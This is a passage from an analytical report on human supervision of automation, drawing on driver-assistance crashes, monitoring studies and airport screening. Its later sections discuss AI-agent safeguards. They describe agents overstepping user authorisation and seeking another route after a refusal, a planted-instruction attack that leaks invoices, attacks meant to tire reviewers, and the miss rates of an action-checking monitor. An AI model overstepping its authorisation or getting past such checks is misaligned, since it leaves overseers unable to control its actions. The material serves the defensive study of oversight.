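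An alarm would have had a better chance, depending on what triggered it. The car first detected Herzberg from about 110 metres away, but an alarm for every detected object would sound constantly. An alarm 1.2 seconds before impact would have come too late, because drivers in a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), which the NTSB cites in its Ford report, took an average of 1.5 to 2 seconds to respond to a hazard after looking back at the road. An alarm triggered by the changing labels could have sounded between those two moments, but whether people would have heeded it depends on how often labels changed harmlessly in ordinary traffic.

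Uber left the operator to spot the hazard without help. "The system is not designed to alert the operator," the NTSB's preliminary report stated, as quoted in Fox News' *Dashcam catches the moment self-driving Uber hits pedestrian*. Uber had also disabled emergency braking while the software was driving, to avoid erratic behaviour, and had turned off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking. It made the Volvo systems available again after the crash.

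An alarm based on the operator's gaze would not have required the software to detect or classify Herzberg. The car already had a camera that filmed the operator looking away. A second operator might have spotted Herzberg or told the first to put the phone away, but Uber had gone from two operators in each test car to one. Even with two operators, each can rely on the other to watch the road.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. It listed four contributing factors: Uber's poor oversight of its operators, Uber's lack of adequate measures against their complacency, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

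### Tesla's Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot used to judge drivers' engagement by the force they applied to the steering wheel. On the drive that ended in the 2016 crash with the white truck in Williston, Florida, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the car detected the driver's hands for 25 seconds, according to the NTSB's Ford report. Before a 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone with Autopilot on. The NTSB responded by asking for performance standards for driver monitoring.

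NHTSA has examined far more Tesla crashes in less depth. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to have been in use. The agency set aside 377 because the evidence was unclear, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or Autopilot was unrelated to the crash. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal.

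For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could measure how long an engaged driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

Drivers therefore had at least five seconds to respond in 54 per cent of these crashes. Investigators could identify how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78 per cent the same was true of steering. One of the fatal crashes, in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, closely resembled the one in Williston. A Tesla hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across its path, which an attentive driver could have seen in time.

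NHTSA concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged, even though they had met Tesla's criteria for engagement. That is the most likely interpretation, but late braking alone doesn't prove that a driver was looking away. The Volvo drivers on the test track near Gothenburg were watching the road and still waited too long because they expected the car to act. A gaze alarm could help a driver who is reading messages, but it wouldn't go off for one who is watching the road and trusting the car.

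Another group of crashes supports transparency more strongly. In 111 of the 956 crashes, the driver seems to have accidentally turned off the automatic steering by moving the wheel, while the car kept controlling its speed. The driver apparently did not notice the change, although the car's software had registered it. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override, so a signal would have had to get the driver's attention immediately, and an icon on a screen would not have been enough.

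These figures cover only known crashes. Tesla receives data mostly about crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and only 18 per cent of crashes reported to US police involve airbag deployment. NHTSA therefore considers the actual crash rate with Autopilot engaged uncertain.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled every US car with Autopilot to add stronger controls and warnings. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). When NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, it opened a query into whether the remedy was adequate. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports at least 20 crashes of updated cars. The agency's tests also found no difference in when the warnings began with the camera obscured. Without the number of miles driven, the crash count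 can't show whether the update reduced the risk.

NHTSA is also investigating Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which still requires supervision. In March 2026 it upgraded one inquiry to an engineering analysis, the step it must take before it can seek a recall. This inquiry covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine incidents, one of them fatal, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. It is the third open investigation of the system, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*. NHTSA is concerned that the software may not detect when glare or fog has impaired its cameras, and so may not warn the driver. A display of the software's confidence would not reveal impairment that the software had failed to detect.

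In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described federal filings about those crashes. Redactions in the filings limit what the public can learn from them.

### Ford's BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia, 2024

BlueCruise is a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain motorways. On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using it hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio, Texas, at about 75 miles an hour and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit a stopped car in Philadelphia at 72 miles an hour and pushed it into a second stopped car. The drivers of both stopped cars died. Neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered away in either crash.

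The Mach-E has a camera on the steering column that tracks the driver's gaze. It alerts a driver who looks away from the road for five seconds without a break, but a glance at the road of just 0.2 seconds can restart the timer. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at:

- the central screen for 1.4 seconds, then the road for 0.4
- the screen for 1.6 seconds, then the road for 0.4
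- the screen for 1 second, then the road for 0.2.

The monitoring system classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

He had also received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. At the second, the Honda was about 270 metres ahead on a straight, lit road with a clear line of sight, and there was still time to act. Within about three seconds he was looking mostly at the screen again. The alert was only a prompt to look at the road, not a warning of an obstacle, and a glance long enough to meet the monitoring system's requirement was too short for him to recognise a stopped car. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention.

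The NTSB compares Ford's timer with the stricter test used by Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. That test counts a driver as distracted after they look away for a total of 10 seconds within a 30-second period, and only a two-second look at the road restarts the count. It would catch many drivers whom Ford's timer misses, but it might not have caught this one. If he looked at the road for two seconds after the second alert, the count would have restarted and could have reached only about five seconds by the time of the crash.

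In Philadelphia, the monitoring system recorded the driver as looking through the windscreen throughout the last five seconds. A photograph from its camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in an identical model, and the system classified his gaze as on the road whenever he looked at a phone held there. The camera faces the driver, so it cannot capture an object between the steering wheel and the windscreen.

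That test shows that the monitoring system was faulty, but not that the fault caused the crash. The NTSB could not examine the driver's phone and says only that she was probably using it. It estimates that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment, and cannabis may have impaired her further. A driver in that state might have failed to react even with her eyes on the road. The monitoring system was not designed to detect impairment.

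She was also driving 27 miles an hour over the limit in a work zone. At her speed, the stopped car would have been in view for at most about five seconds, compared with nearly eight at the limit, and another car may have blocked her view for part of that time. The NTSB counts speed as a contributing factor and thinks the car's collision systems would have been more likely to help at 45 miles an hour. In San Antonio, the drunk driver was the one in the stationary Honda, which may be why the car had stopped there.

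A more transparent display would have helped little in the Philadelphia crash. The car's record of the lane ahead contains no vehicle from 1.6 to 0.6 seconds before impact, so an accurate display would have shown an empty lane. The stopped car first appears in the record 0.4 seconds before impact, with a confidence of 0, when automatic braking required a confidence of 5.

Ford had designed the cruise control so that, above 65 miles an hour, it would not slow down for vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving. The owner's manual did not mention this limit, though Ford could have explained it in advance. The NTSB writes that unfamiliarity with the system's capabilities was not a factor in either crash, but it had not established how familiar the Philadelphia driver was with the car, and the San Antonio driver could not have learned of this limit from the manual. Even a warning might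 not have been enough, since a similar one had not been for many of the Volvo drivers in Gothenburg.

Ford told investigators that it had limited the cruise control to prevent false alarms, in which a car brakes suddenly for a sign or a bridge and endangers the traffic behind it. It considers its approach consistent with the rest of the industry. It also said it did not expect current sensors to identify a stationary vehicle confidently enough to brake under such conditions.

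This is a reasonable defence of the braking software, but it makes the driver's attention more important, so the weaknesses of the monitoring are harder to excuse. The NTSB recommended that Ford's new cars warn drivers when short glances away from the road add up, distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it, and give alerts sooner. It still considers Ford's camera an improvement on steering force alone, and both Consumer Reports and the IIHS had rated BlueCruise favourably compared with its competitors.

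### Where supervision failed

Of the five steps to stopping a failure, looking was usually the first to go wrong.

| Crash | First step that failed | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Look: the operator was watching her phone | Whether she would have reacted in time, though the NTSB thinks it likely |
| Mountain View | Look: the driver was playing a game | How he would have responded if he had looked |
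| NHTSA's frontal Tesla crashes | Mostly look, or recognise that the car would not act | Braking and steering records cannot separate the two |
| San Antonio | Look: glances were too short to notice the Honda properly | What he saw after the second alert |
| Philadelphia | Probably look, because of the phone | Alcohol could have impaired every step |

In these cases, the software had also missed or misjudged the hazard, which is why it needed a supervisor. In Tempe, it had detected something for 5.6 seconds, so an alarm based on its uncertainty could have given the operator several seconds of warning. In Philadelphia, the same kind of alarm would have been based on less than half a second of evidence. Only a signal about the driver could have come earlier, but the system that should have provided it had classed her as attentive.

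## Trials of measures that keep supervisors checking

Since a display does little for a supervisor who isn't looking, other measures try to keep people checking by prompting them, giving them a reason to look, or arranging the work so that they still can. Cabrall and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation*, sorted such proposals into six areas:

1. Avoid the role, for example by not selling cars that need constant supervision.
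2. Reduce it, by automating less or for shorter periods.
3. Change how it feels, so that drivers think more depends on them.
4. Train, select or reward supervisors.
5. Support their thinking, through displays and better mental models.
6. Use the surroundings, for example by showing how the car's limits relate to the traffic ahead.

Three raters then matched 34 publications to these areas. About 70 per cent or more of the publications addressed areas 5 and 6, about half addressed areas 2 and 4, and under 5 per cent proposed avoiding the supervisory role. These figures measure how often publications addressed each area, not how well the measures worked. The search terms were about keeping people's attention in supervisory control, so the search was unlikely to find papers that argued against giving people that role. The raters often disagreed, and all three chose the same main area for only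 six publications.

Transparency mostly belongs to area 5, one of the two most popular areas. Measures in area 3 can undermine it. For example, Cabrall and colleagues cite Donald Norman's (2007) suggestion that a car could steer precisely but feel loose and wobbly, so that its driver takes more care. A driver who discovered this would have reason to doubt the car's other signals too.

The six areas are meant to complement the measure that carmakers already use, which is to detect an inattentive driver and react.

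### How drivers respond to monitoring

Driver monitoring systems warn drivers who fail an attention check for long enough. Some cars measure force or touch on the steering wheel, while others use a camera to track the driver's head and eyes. Cabrall and colleagues used owners' videos to time the warnings and later responses in Teslas from about 2017. After a first message to hold the wheel, the edge of the display pulsed at 2 seconds, and beeps followed at 15 and 25 seconds. At 30 seconds, the car began to slow down and disabled automatic steering for the rest of the drive. The hazard lights came on at 37 seconds.

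IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes how 14 people new to partial automation responded to such warnings over a month in a 2020 Tesla Model 3. They drove just over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds, so only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, 12 of them for the same driver.

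Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of first reminders rose by 26 per cent and the rate of escalations fell by 64 per cent. Around the warnings, drivers increasingly looked away from the road, did other things and took both hands off the wheel. They also let go again sooner once a warning stopped. A carmaker that counted only escalations would wrongly conclude that its drivers had become more attentive.

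About half of the warnings came when the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but wasn't moving it enough. Drivers could reasonably learn that a reminder meant they should nudge the wheel. The study had no group without reminders, so it can't show how attentive these drivers would have been without them.

In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) studied 29 people who each drove a Volvo for four weeks. The carmaker updated the software twice during the study. The last group, of nine drivers, received warnings that grew louder and more urgent if they kept their hands off the wheel. This group was the most distracted, spending 22.6 per cent of their motorway driving time on tasks such as handling a phone or eating, compared with 13.4 and 11.8 per cent in the earlier groups.

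The new warnings may not have caused this. Reagan and colleagues had recruited the last group for more motorway driving, and its training emphasised the automation's benefits, whereas the earlier training emphasised its limits. The results still show a weakness of monitoring drivers' hands. Drivers in all three groups had both hands off the wheel for less than 1 per cent of the time, but a driver can hold the wheel with one hand and a phone with the other.

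Eye tracking is better, but it only helps keep drivers looking at the road, and nearly all the drivers who crashed in the Gothenburg experiment were looking at the road.

### What the standards require

The strictest published test in the United States is voluntary. In IIHS's *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation Test Protocol and Rating Guidelines* (2024), a tester looks down at the centre of the steering wheel while holding a smartphone-sized foam block. To earn the top rating for reminders, the car must alert the tester in two ways, such as by sight and sound, within 10 seconds, and must add a third kind of alert or begin an emergency slowdown within 20 seconds. The full emergency procedure includes slowing within 35 seconds, calling for help and locking the driver out of the automation for the rest of the drive. Testers also try to defeat the monitoring by covering the camera, draping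 cheesecloth over their faces and strapping a weight to the wheel.

Even an alert that sounds after a driver has looked away for 10 seconds can come too late. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard was visible in 109 frontal Tesla crashes, and in 90 of them it was visible for less than 10 seconds. A driver who looked away just as one of those hazards appeared would have hit it before the alert sounded.

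IIHS's *Partial automation safeguards* lists ratings for 14 systems in cars from model years 2021 to 2024. None was good, one was acceptable, two were marginal and 11 were poor. Ford's BlueCruise in the Mustang Mach-E was poor overall but earned the top rating for attention reminders. A test based on one long lapse can't detect the weakness seen in San Antonio, where the driver's short glances at the road kept restarting the timer.

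Euro NCAP gave driver monitoring more weight in 2026. Auto Express reported that drowsiness and distraction alerts would be worth 25 points, up from 2, although the scoring scheme was also changing. In Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026), manufacturers declare how long a driver must look away before the car classes it as a long distraction. Assessors also drive each car on the road, and Euro NCAP may withhold the points if drivers would find the monitoring seriously unacceptable. This sensibly discourages carmakers from chasing points with constant alarms, but it also limits how strict the distraction timer can be.

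UN Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance requires drivers to monitor the surroundings and the system at all times. Regulators have been revising how cars enforce this. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) describes a draft from March 2026 that changes the criteria for visual engagement and the rules on when a car on a motorway-like road may refrain from asking the driver to hold the wheel. GRVA, the UN working party on automated vehicles, has also adopted a draft series of amendments. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that more hands-off driving and more manoeuvres started by the car could bring these systems too close to automated driving.

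China's industry ministry published a draft mandatory standard in September 2025 that would also require cars to check drivers' hands and gaze. All these rules test how a car responds to an inattentive driver, which is easier to measure than whether the driver then prevents a failure.

### Planted test items

Airport screeners face the same difficulty as supervisors of reliable machines, because almost every bag is harmless. Threat image projection software deals with this by inserting pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags, so that screeners see threats often enough to expect them. After the screener responds, the screen shows that the threat was a test, whether the screener spotted it or missed it.

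Signal detection theory shows how much planting test failures could help. In the earlier calculation, the ideal supervisor had a d′ of 2 and real failures occurred in 1 case in 1,000. If an employer plants nine test failures for every real one and penalises the supervisor equally for missing either, about 1 case in 100 is a real or planted failure, and β falls from 10 to 1. The supervisor then detects 84 per cent of failures instead of 44, but false alarms rise from about 16 to 160 in every 1,000 normal cases. Planted failures therefore suit work in which alarms can be checked quickly, for example by opening a bag.

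The gain depends on the test items resembling real failures. If screeners can recognise a pasted image by its edges, they may learn to spot the tests without getting better at finding bombs. Employers also can't plant failures that nobody has thought of.

Planted items can also measure attention, but a reliable estimate takes time. If a screener catches 40 of 50 planted threats, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their true detection rate runs from about 67 to 89 per cent. A manager who compared two screeners after a week could easily rank them wrongly.

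Planting failures in cars on public roads would be dangerous, but doing so with AI agents is much easier. A company could regularly plant harmless test commands, as Anthropic's trial did, and immediately tell people what they missed. This might help people look and notice, and perhaps also recognise failures, since the programmers in the silent-defect experiment improved after learning how they had done.

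### Breaks, rotation and shift length

Researchers can also use planted threats to measure how long people can keep watching in a real job, because the right answer is known. European rules require airport screeners to take a break or change tasks after 20 minutes of X-ray screening. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, tested longer periods at an international airport for four months. Twenty-two screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time, while 19 kept to 20 minutes.

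Detection rates stayed steady through the hour when the workload was light or average. When it was heavy, screeners sped up and detected fewer threats as the hour went on. Buser and colleagues suggest that regulators consider time limits of 30 or 40 minutes. Screeners have to decide about every bag, which may be why their performance declined less than that of Mackworth's participants, who mostly had nothing to report. A limit that works at an airport may therefore be too long for someone watching a screen that rarely requires a response.

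What people do during a break also matters. In *Rest is best*, Helton and Russell (2015) interrupted a vigilance task with either a rest or another task and found that people recovered best when they rested. A developer who answers email between stretches of supervising an agent may recover less than one who leaves the desk to rest.

How much rotation disrupts supervision depends on the work. A new screener can judge the next bag without knowing about the last one. But a plant operator needs time to get a feel for the process, as Bainbridge observed, so replacing operators every 20 minutes could leave nobody with a good understanding of the plant's condition.

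A driver alone in a car has nobody to take turns with. They can switch the automation off and drive for a while, which changes the task but isn't a rest. Breaks mainly help people keep looking and noticing, and do little for a driver who is wide awake but expects the car to brake.

### Cognitive forcing

Doctors use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt quick judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the same idea to AI advice. They analysed data from 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient in three-quarters of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. Some participants saw this advice immediately, in some cases with the system's confidence. Others had to ask for the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice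 first. The figures below are for choosing which ingredient to remove.

| | Advice shown immediately | Cognitive forcing | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | |
| Chose correctly when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose correctly across all meals | 56% | 57% | 42% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance on the AI by a quarter. But on decisions the AI got wrong, people with forcing still chose correctly only about half as often as people who had no AI.

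Overall accuracy hardly changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy from about 72 to 67 per cent on the meals the AI got right. That trade-off is worthwhile if missed failures do serious harm.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between what works and what people accept, but average trust and liking were only slightly, and not significantly, lower with forcing.

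They also looked at whether forcing mainly helps people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people improved more than others at the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. But both groups improved about equally at finding the ingredient to remove, from 8 to 29 per cent among those who enjoy hard thinking and from 9 to 26 per cent among the others.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested cognitive forcing on plans written by a language model. The 214 participants reviewed a plan and a draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step. Another had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed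 or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth just clicked a button to proceed.

In separate interviews, one participant who had skimmed a draft went back to the plan when asked about assumptions, and then realised that the AI seemed to have assumed access to information missing from the source material.

In the main experiment, people who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed outputs, but the only significant difference was from the "what if" group, which accepted the most. The difference from the group with no question could be due to chance. The evidence is therefore weaker than Ghosh and colleagues suggest when they write that the question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively.

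In a further analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback were lower with the assumptions question, at 0.45 times the odds with no question. However, this analysis reverses the order of all four groups in the unadjusted results. It also shows flawed outputs as easier to judge than sound ones, while the unadjusted results show them as harder. Both reversals would occur if the analysis had counted inaccurate answers as accurate. If so, it would favour the assumptions question, but the published results don't show whether this happened.

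Cognitive forcing helps people recognise a failure and decide what to do. It needs a moment when the person has to make a decision, so it suits reviewing plans better than supervising driving. A 30-second wait at each of 50 approval prompts would add 25 minutes to a session, and people might spend the wait on something else. Using cognitive forcing only for a few risky actions would take less time and might delay approval fatigue.

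### Letting people meet failures in training

Telling people that a machine can fail is the easiest form of training, but it did not prevent the crashes in Gothenburg. In *Misuse of automated decision aids*, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether experiencing failures helps. Twenty-four participants managed a simulated process plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Some had only been told that the aid might be wrong, while others had also encountered wrong diagnoses during training.

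The people who had seen the aid fail checked more of the information needed to verify its later diagnoses, but they still didn't check all of it. With about 12 people in each group, the experiment was too small to show whether the extra checking prevented mistakes. For example, if 4 people in one group and 1 in the other had followed a wrong diagnosis, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

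This training should encourage people to check, and it may also help them recognise the kinds of failure they have practised. The effect may fade, however. In the silent-defect experiment, programmers took extra care after a visible failure, but that care seemed to fade. Showing too many failures could also make people reject good advice. Regular refreshers with a realistic mix of right and wrong outputs seem better than one dramatic demonstration, but they still need to be tested in a trial.

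### Practising without the automation

A supervisor who checks carefully can still miss a failure if they have lost the skill to recognise it. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI systems can highlight possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres began using it.

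Before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of unaided colonoscopies (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in unaided colonoscopies was 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). Each period lasted only about three months, so if AI caused the decline, it did so quickly.

Because this was a comparison over time and not an experiment, differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the decline. The doctors may also have kept their skill but searched less carefully because they were used to the highlighting. That would be easier to reverse than lost skill, since a reminder that the AI is off might be enough.

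One response to the loss of skill is to schedule regular work without the automation, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend for people who supervise AI agents. This should help supervisors recognise failures and act in time. The colonoscopy study measured a possible loss of skill and did not test this remedy. It still gives reason for caution, because the doctors' detection rate in unaided cases fell even though they were still doing some colonoscopies without AI. Occasional practice may not be enough, or it may need feedback on what the person missed.

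If the AI finds growths that doctors would miss, some patients lose that benefit when doctors practise without it. Hospitals could avoid this by having doctors practise on recorded procedures, or by showing the AI's findings only after the doctor has searched. Programmers can practise with fewer drawbacks by writing a function before seeing the agent's version.

### Handing work back at intervals

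To interrupt long periods of passive watching, adaptive automation returns tasks to the person during normal operation, then takes them back. The change may follow a timetable, an event, the person's performance, or signs of overload or inattention. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), which Cabrall and colleagues describe, people who had temporarily taken control later monitored the automation better than people who had left it on throughout.

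Johnson (2025) pooled 35 studies in *Teaming With Technology* and found that adaptive automation improved task performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and safety-related measures by about 0.30, while reducing workload by about 0.50. If half of supervisors would otherwise respond well enough to a failure, an improvement of 0.30 standard deviations would raise that share to about 62 per cent.

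These averages call for caution. Johnson combined comparisons with fixed automation and comparisons with fully manual work, so part of the benefit may come from having any automation at all rather than from handing work back. Few studies measured accidents, so the safety figure relies on substitutes such as situation awareness and recovery from failures. None of the studies measured whether people kept their skills over the long term.

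The gains also depend on what triggers the change. In Johnson's analysis, changes based on the person's state brought the largest gains, while changes based on performance brought the smallest and least consistent ones. People can find it stressful when a machine takes over because they have made a mistake, and in some of the studies, performance-based changes increased workload, fatigue and anxiety.

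Frequent switching between manual and automatic control also has drawbacks. Scallen, Hancock and Duley (1995) alternated the two every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. According to Cabrall and colleagues, people performed better with the shorter cycles but had to work harder and favour one part of the task over others. The experimenters concluded that very short cycles disrupt performance when people have several things to do.

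Returning control to drivers at regular intervals may be safer than returning it when they stop paying attention. In a simulator study, Merat and colleagues (2014) found that drivers controlled the car better after regular handovers than after handovers triggered by looking away from the road. A handover triggered by inattention gives control to someone who doesn't know what is happening. Scheduled handovers on clear stretches of road could help drivers look more often and stay in practice for taking over. But they would also remove some of the convenience that persuaded drivers to buy the system, and drivers could respond by choosing a car without scheduled handovers.

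## Measures that ask less of the supervisor

Even a driver who takes the wheel back every few minutes has to watch the road in between. Designers can make safety depend less on that watching by adding automatic safeguards that stop failures or by asking for a person's attention only at certain moments. These designs introduce new failures, often because the person knows little about what is happening when their attention is needed.

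### Emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking acts when a collision is imminent, whether or not the driver has noticed. After the two fatal BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) asked Ford to let new cars use BlueCruise only while emergency braking is on. It also asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on combining partial automation with emergency braking in all makers' cars. The NTSB didn't estimate in its letters how many crashes this would prevent. The insurance analyses, which found no clear added benefit from partial automation, offer some indirect support.

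A barrier helps most when it fails on different occasions from the system it backs up. Suppose driving software misses 1 hazard in 10,000 and the emergency brake misses 1 in 10. If the two fail independently, 1 hazard in 100,000 gets past both. If they share a camera, the brake might miss 8 in 10 of the hazards the software misses, and 1 in 12,500 would get past both. A brake with its own sensors would cost more but be less likely to miss the same hazards.

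### A checker for AI agents

An AI agent's equivalent of the emergency brake is a second program that screens actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, run unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, because the developer can review and undo them. For everything else, a language model decides whether the action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it.

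The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic hides the agent's own commentary from it so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It also hides the results of the agent's actions, such as the text of a web page, because an attacker may have planted instructions there. When Anthropic tried including both the commentary and the results, the checker did worse at catching agents that overstepped their instructions. But because of these restrictions, the checker can't tell whether an agent that cancels "job abc123" looked the name up or invented it.

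The checker works in two stages. A quick first pass blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged.

| | First pass alone | Both passes |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempted data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second pass cuts the number of harmless actions blocked from about 850 to 40 but increases the number of misses. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for overeager actions could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some code doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the code's history.

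Anthropic later had Apollo Research, an AI safety company, insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After improvements, the checker's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 per cent. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. The attacks were more malicious than an agent's ordinary mistakes, so 7 per cent is not an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

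After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person for approval. By then the agent has attempted several actions that looked risky, and the person may have been doing something else for hours. The hardest decisions of the session may therefore go to someone who hasn't been following it. If the agent is running where there is nobody to ask, the software shuts it down.

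The checker blocked many more of the dangerous commands than the paid testers did, but Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step back for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which may be hard for users used to an agent that no longer asks for approval. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, so many users now have it without choosing it.

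### Sandboxes and reversible actions

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so a mistake nobody catches does little damage. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, since someone has to configure each new capability, and an agent that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) adds that running sandboxed actions without approval is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly. A wrong setting could go unnoticed for months, because the agent would seem to work normally.

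Making actions reversible reduces the loss from each failure, which also reduces the value of checking. In the earlier invoice example, each check saved the supervisor an average of 1.8 seconds, because an uncaught failure took an hour to repair. If an undo button cut the repair to one minute, each check would save only 0.03 seconds, and skipping it would be sensible. But an undo button helps only if someone discovers the failure, and the programmers who missed silent defects would have had no reason to press it. It also can't recall an email or a leaked password.

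### Fewer approval prompts

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had approved everything automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt gave too little information. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The study collected only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

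One remedy is to request approval only for the actions that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that always refuses some actions, always allows others, and sends only the remainder to a person. It sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could reverse them. If a developer gets 100 prompts a day and spends 10 seconds on each, approvals take about 17 minutes. Five prompts at a minute each would take 5 minutes and give the developer time to read them.

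The gate's new weakness is that it may sort actions wrongly, allowing one that is harmless alone but harmful after what came before. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so nothing in the request looks wrong.

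They gave 80 volunteers one of four kinds of prompt and asked each to approve or refuse 12 actions, half of them harmful.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, user's instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
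| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

This is good evidence that a transparent prompt can help people who are already deciding. Most of the improvement came from adding information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the difference from the log was small enough to be due to chance. When the harm ran through several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 harmful actions with each design.

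The benefit would be harder to keep in ordinary use. With the best prompt, people refused about one harmless action in seven, which is tolerable when half of all actions are harmful. If only 1 in 1,000 were harmful, people would refuse more than 140 harmless actions for each harmful one, and would surely soon start to approve more readily. The researchers' monitoring software worked better when it blocked actions itself, cutting the share of harmful effects that one agent carried out from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent.

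Batching is another way to ask less often. A developer who reviews ten related actions together might notice that the report going to the auditor contains raw invoices, which would be hard to see from ten separate prompts. But one careless click approves all ten, and the agent has to wait or work on something else until the batch is ready. Batching suits actions that can wait, such as sending a day's emails, better than steps that depend on one another.

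Attackers can also exploit whatever prompts remain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or show them harmless-looking summaries. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that an agent may respond to a refusal by looking for another way to do the same thing. A refusal therefore has to cover the outcome as well as the particular command.

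### Alarms and false alarms

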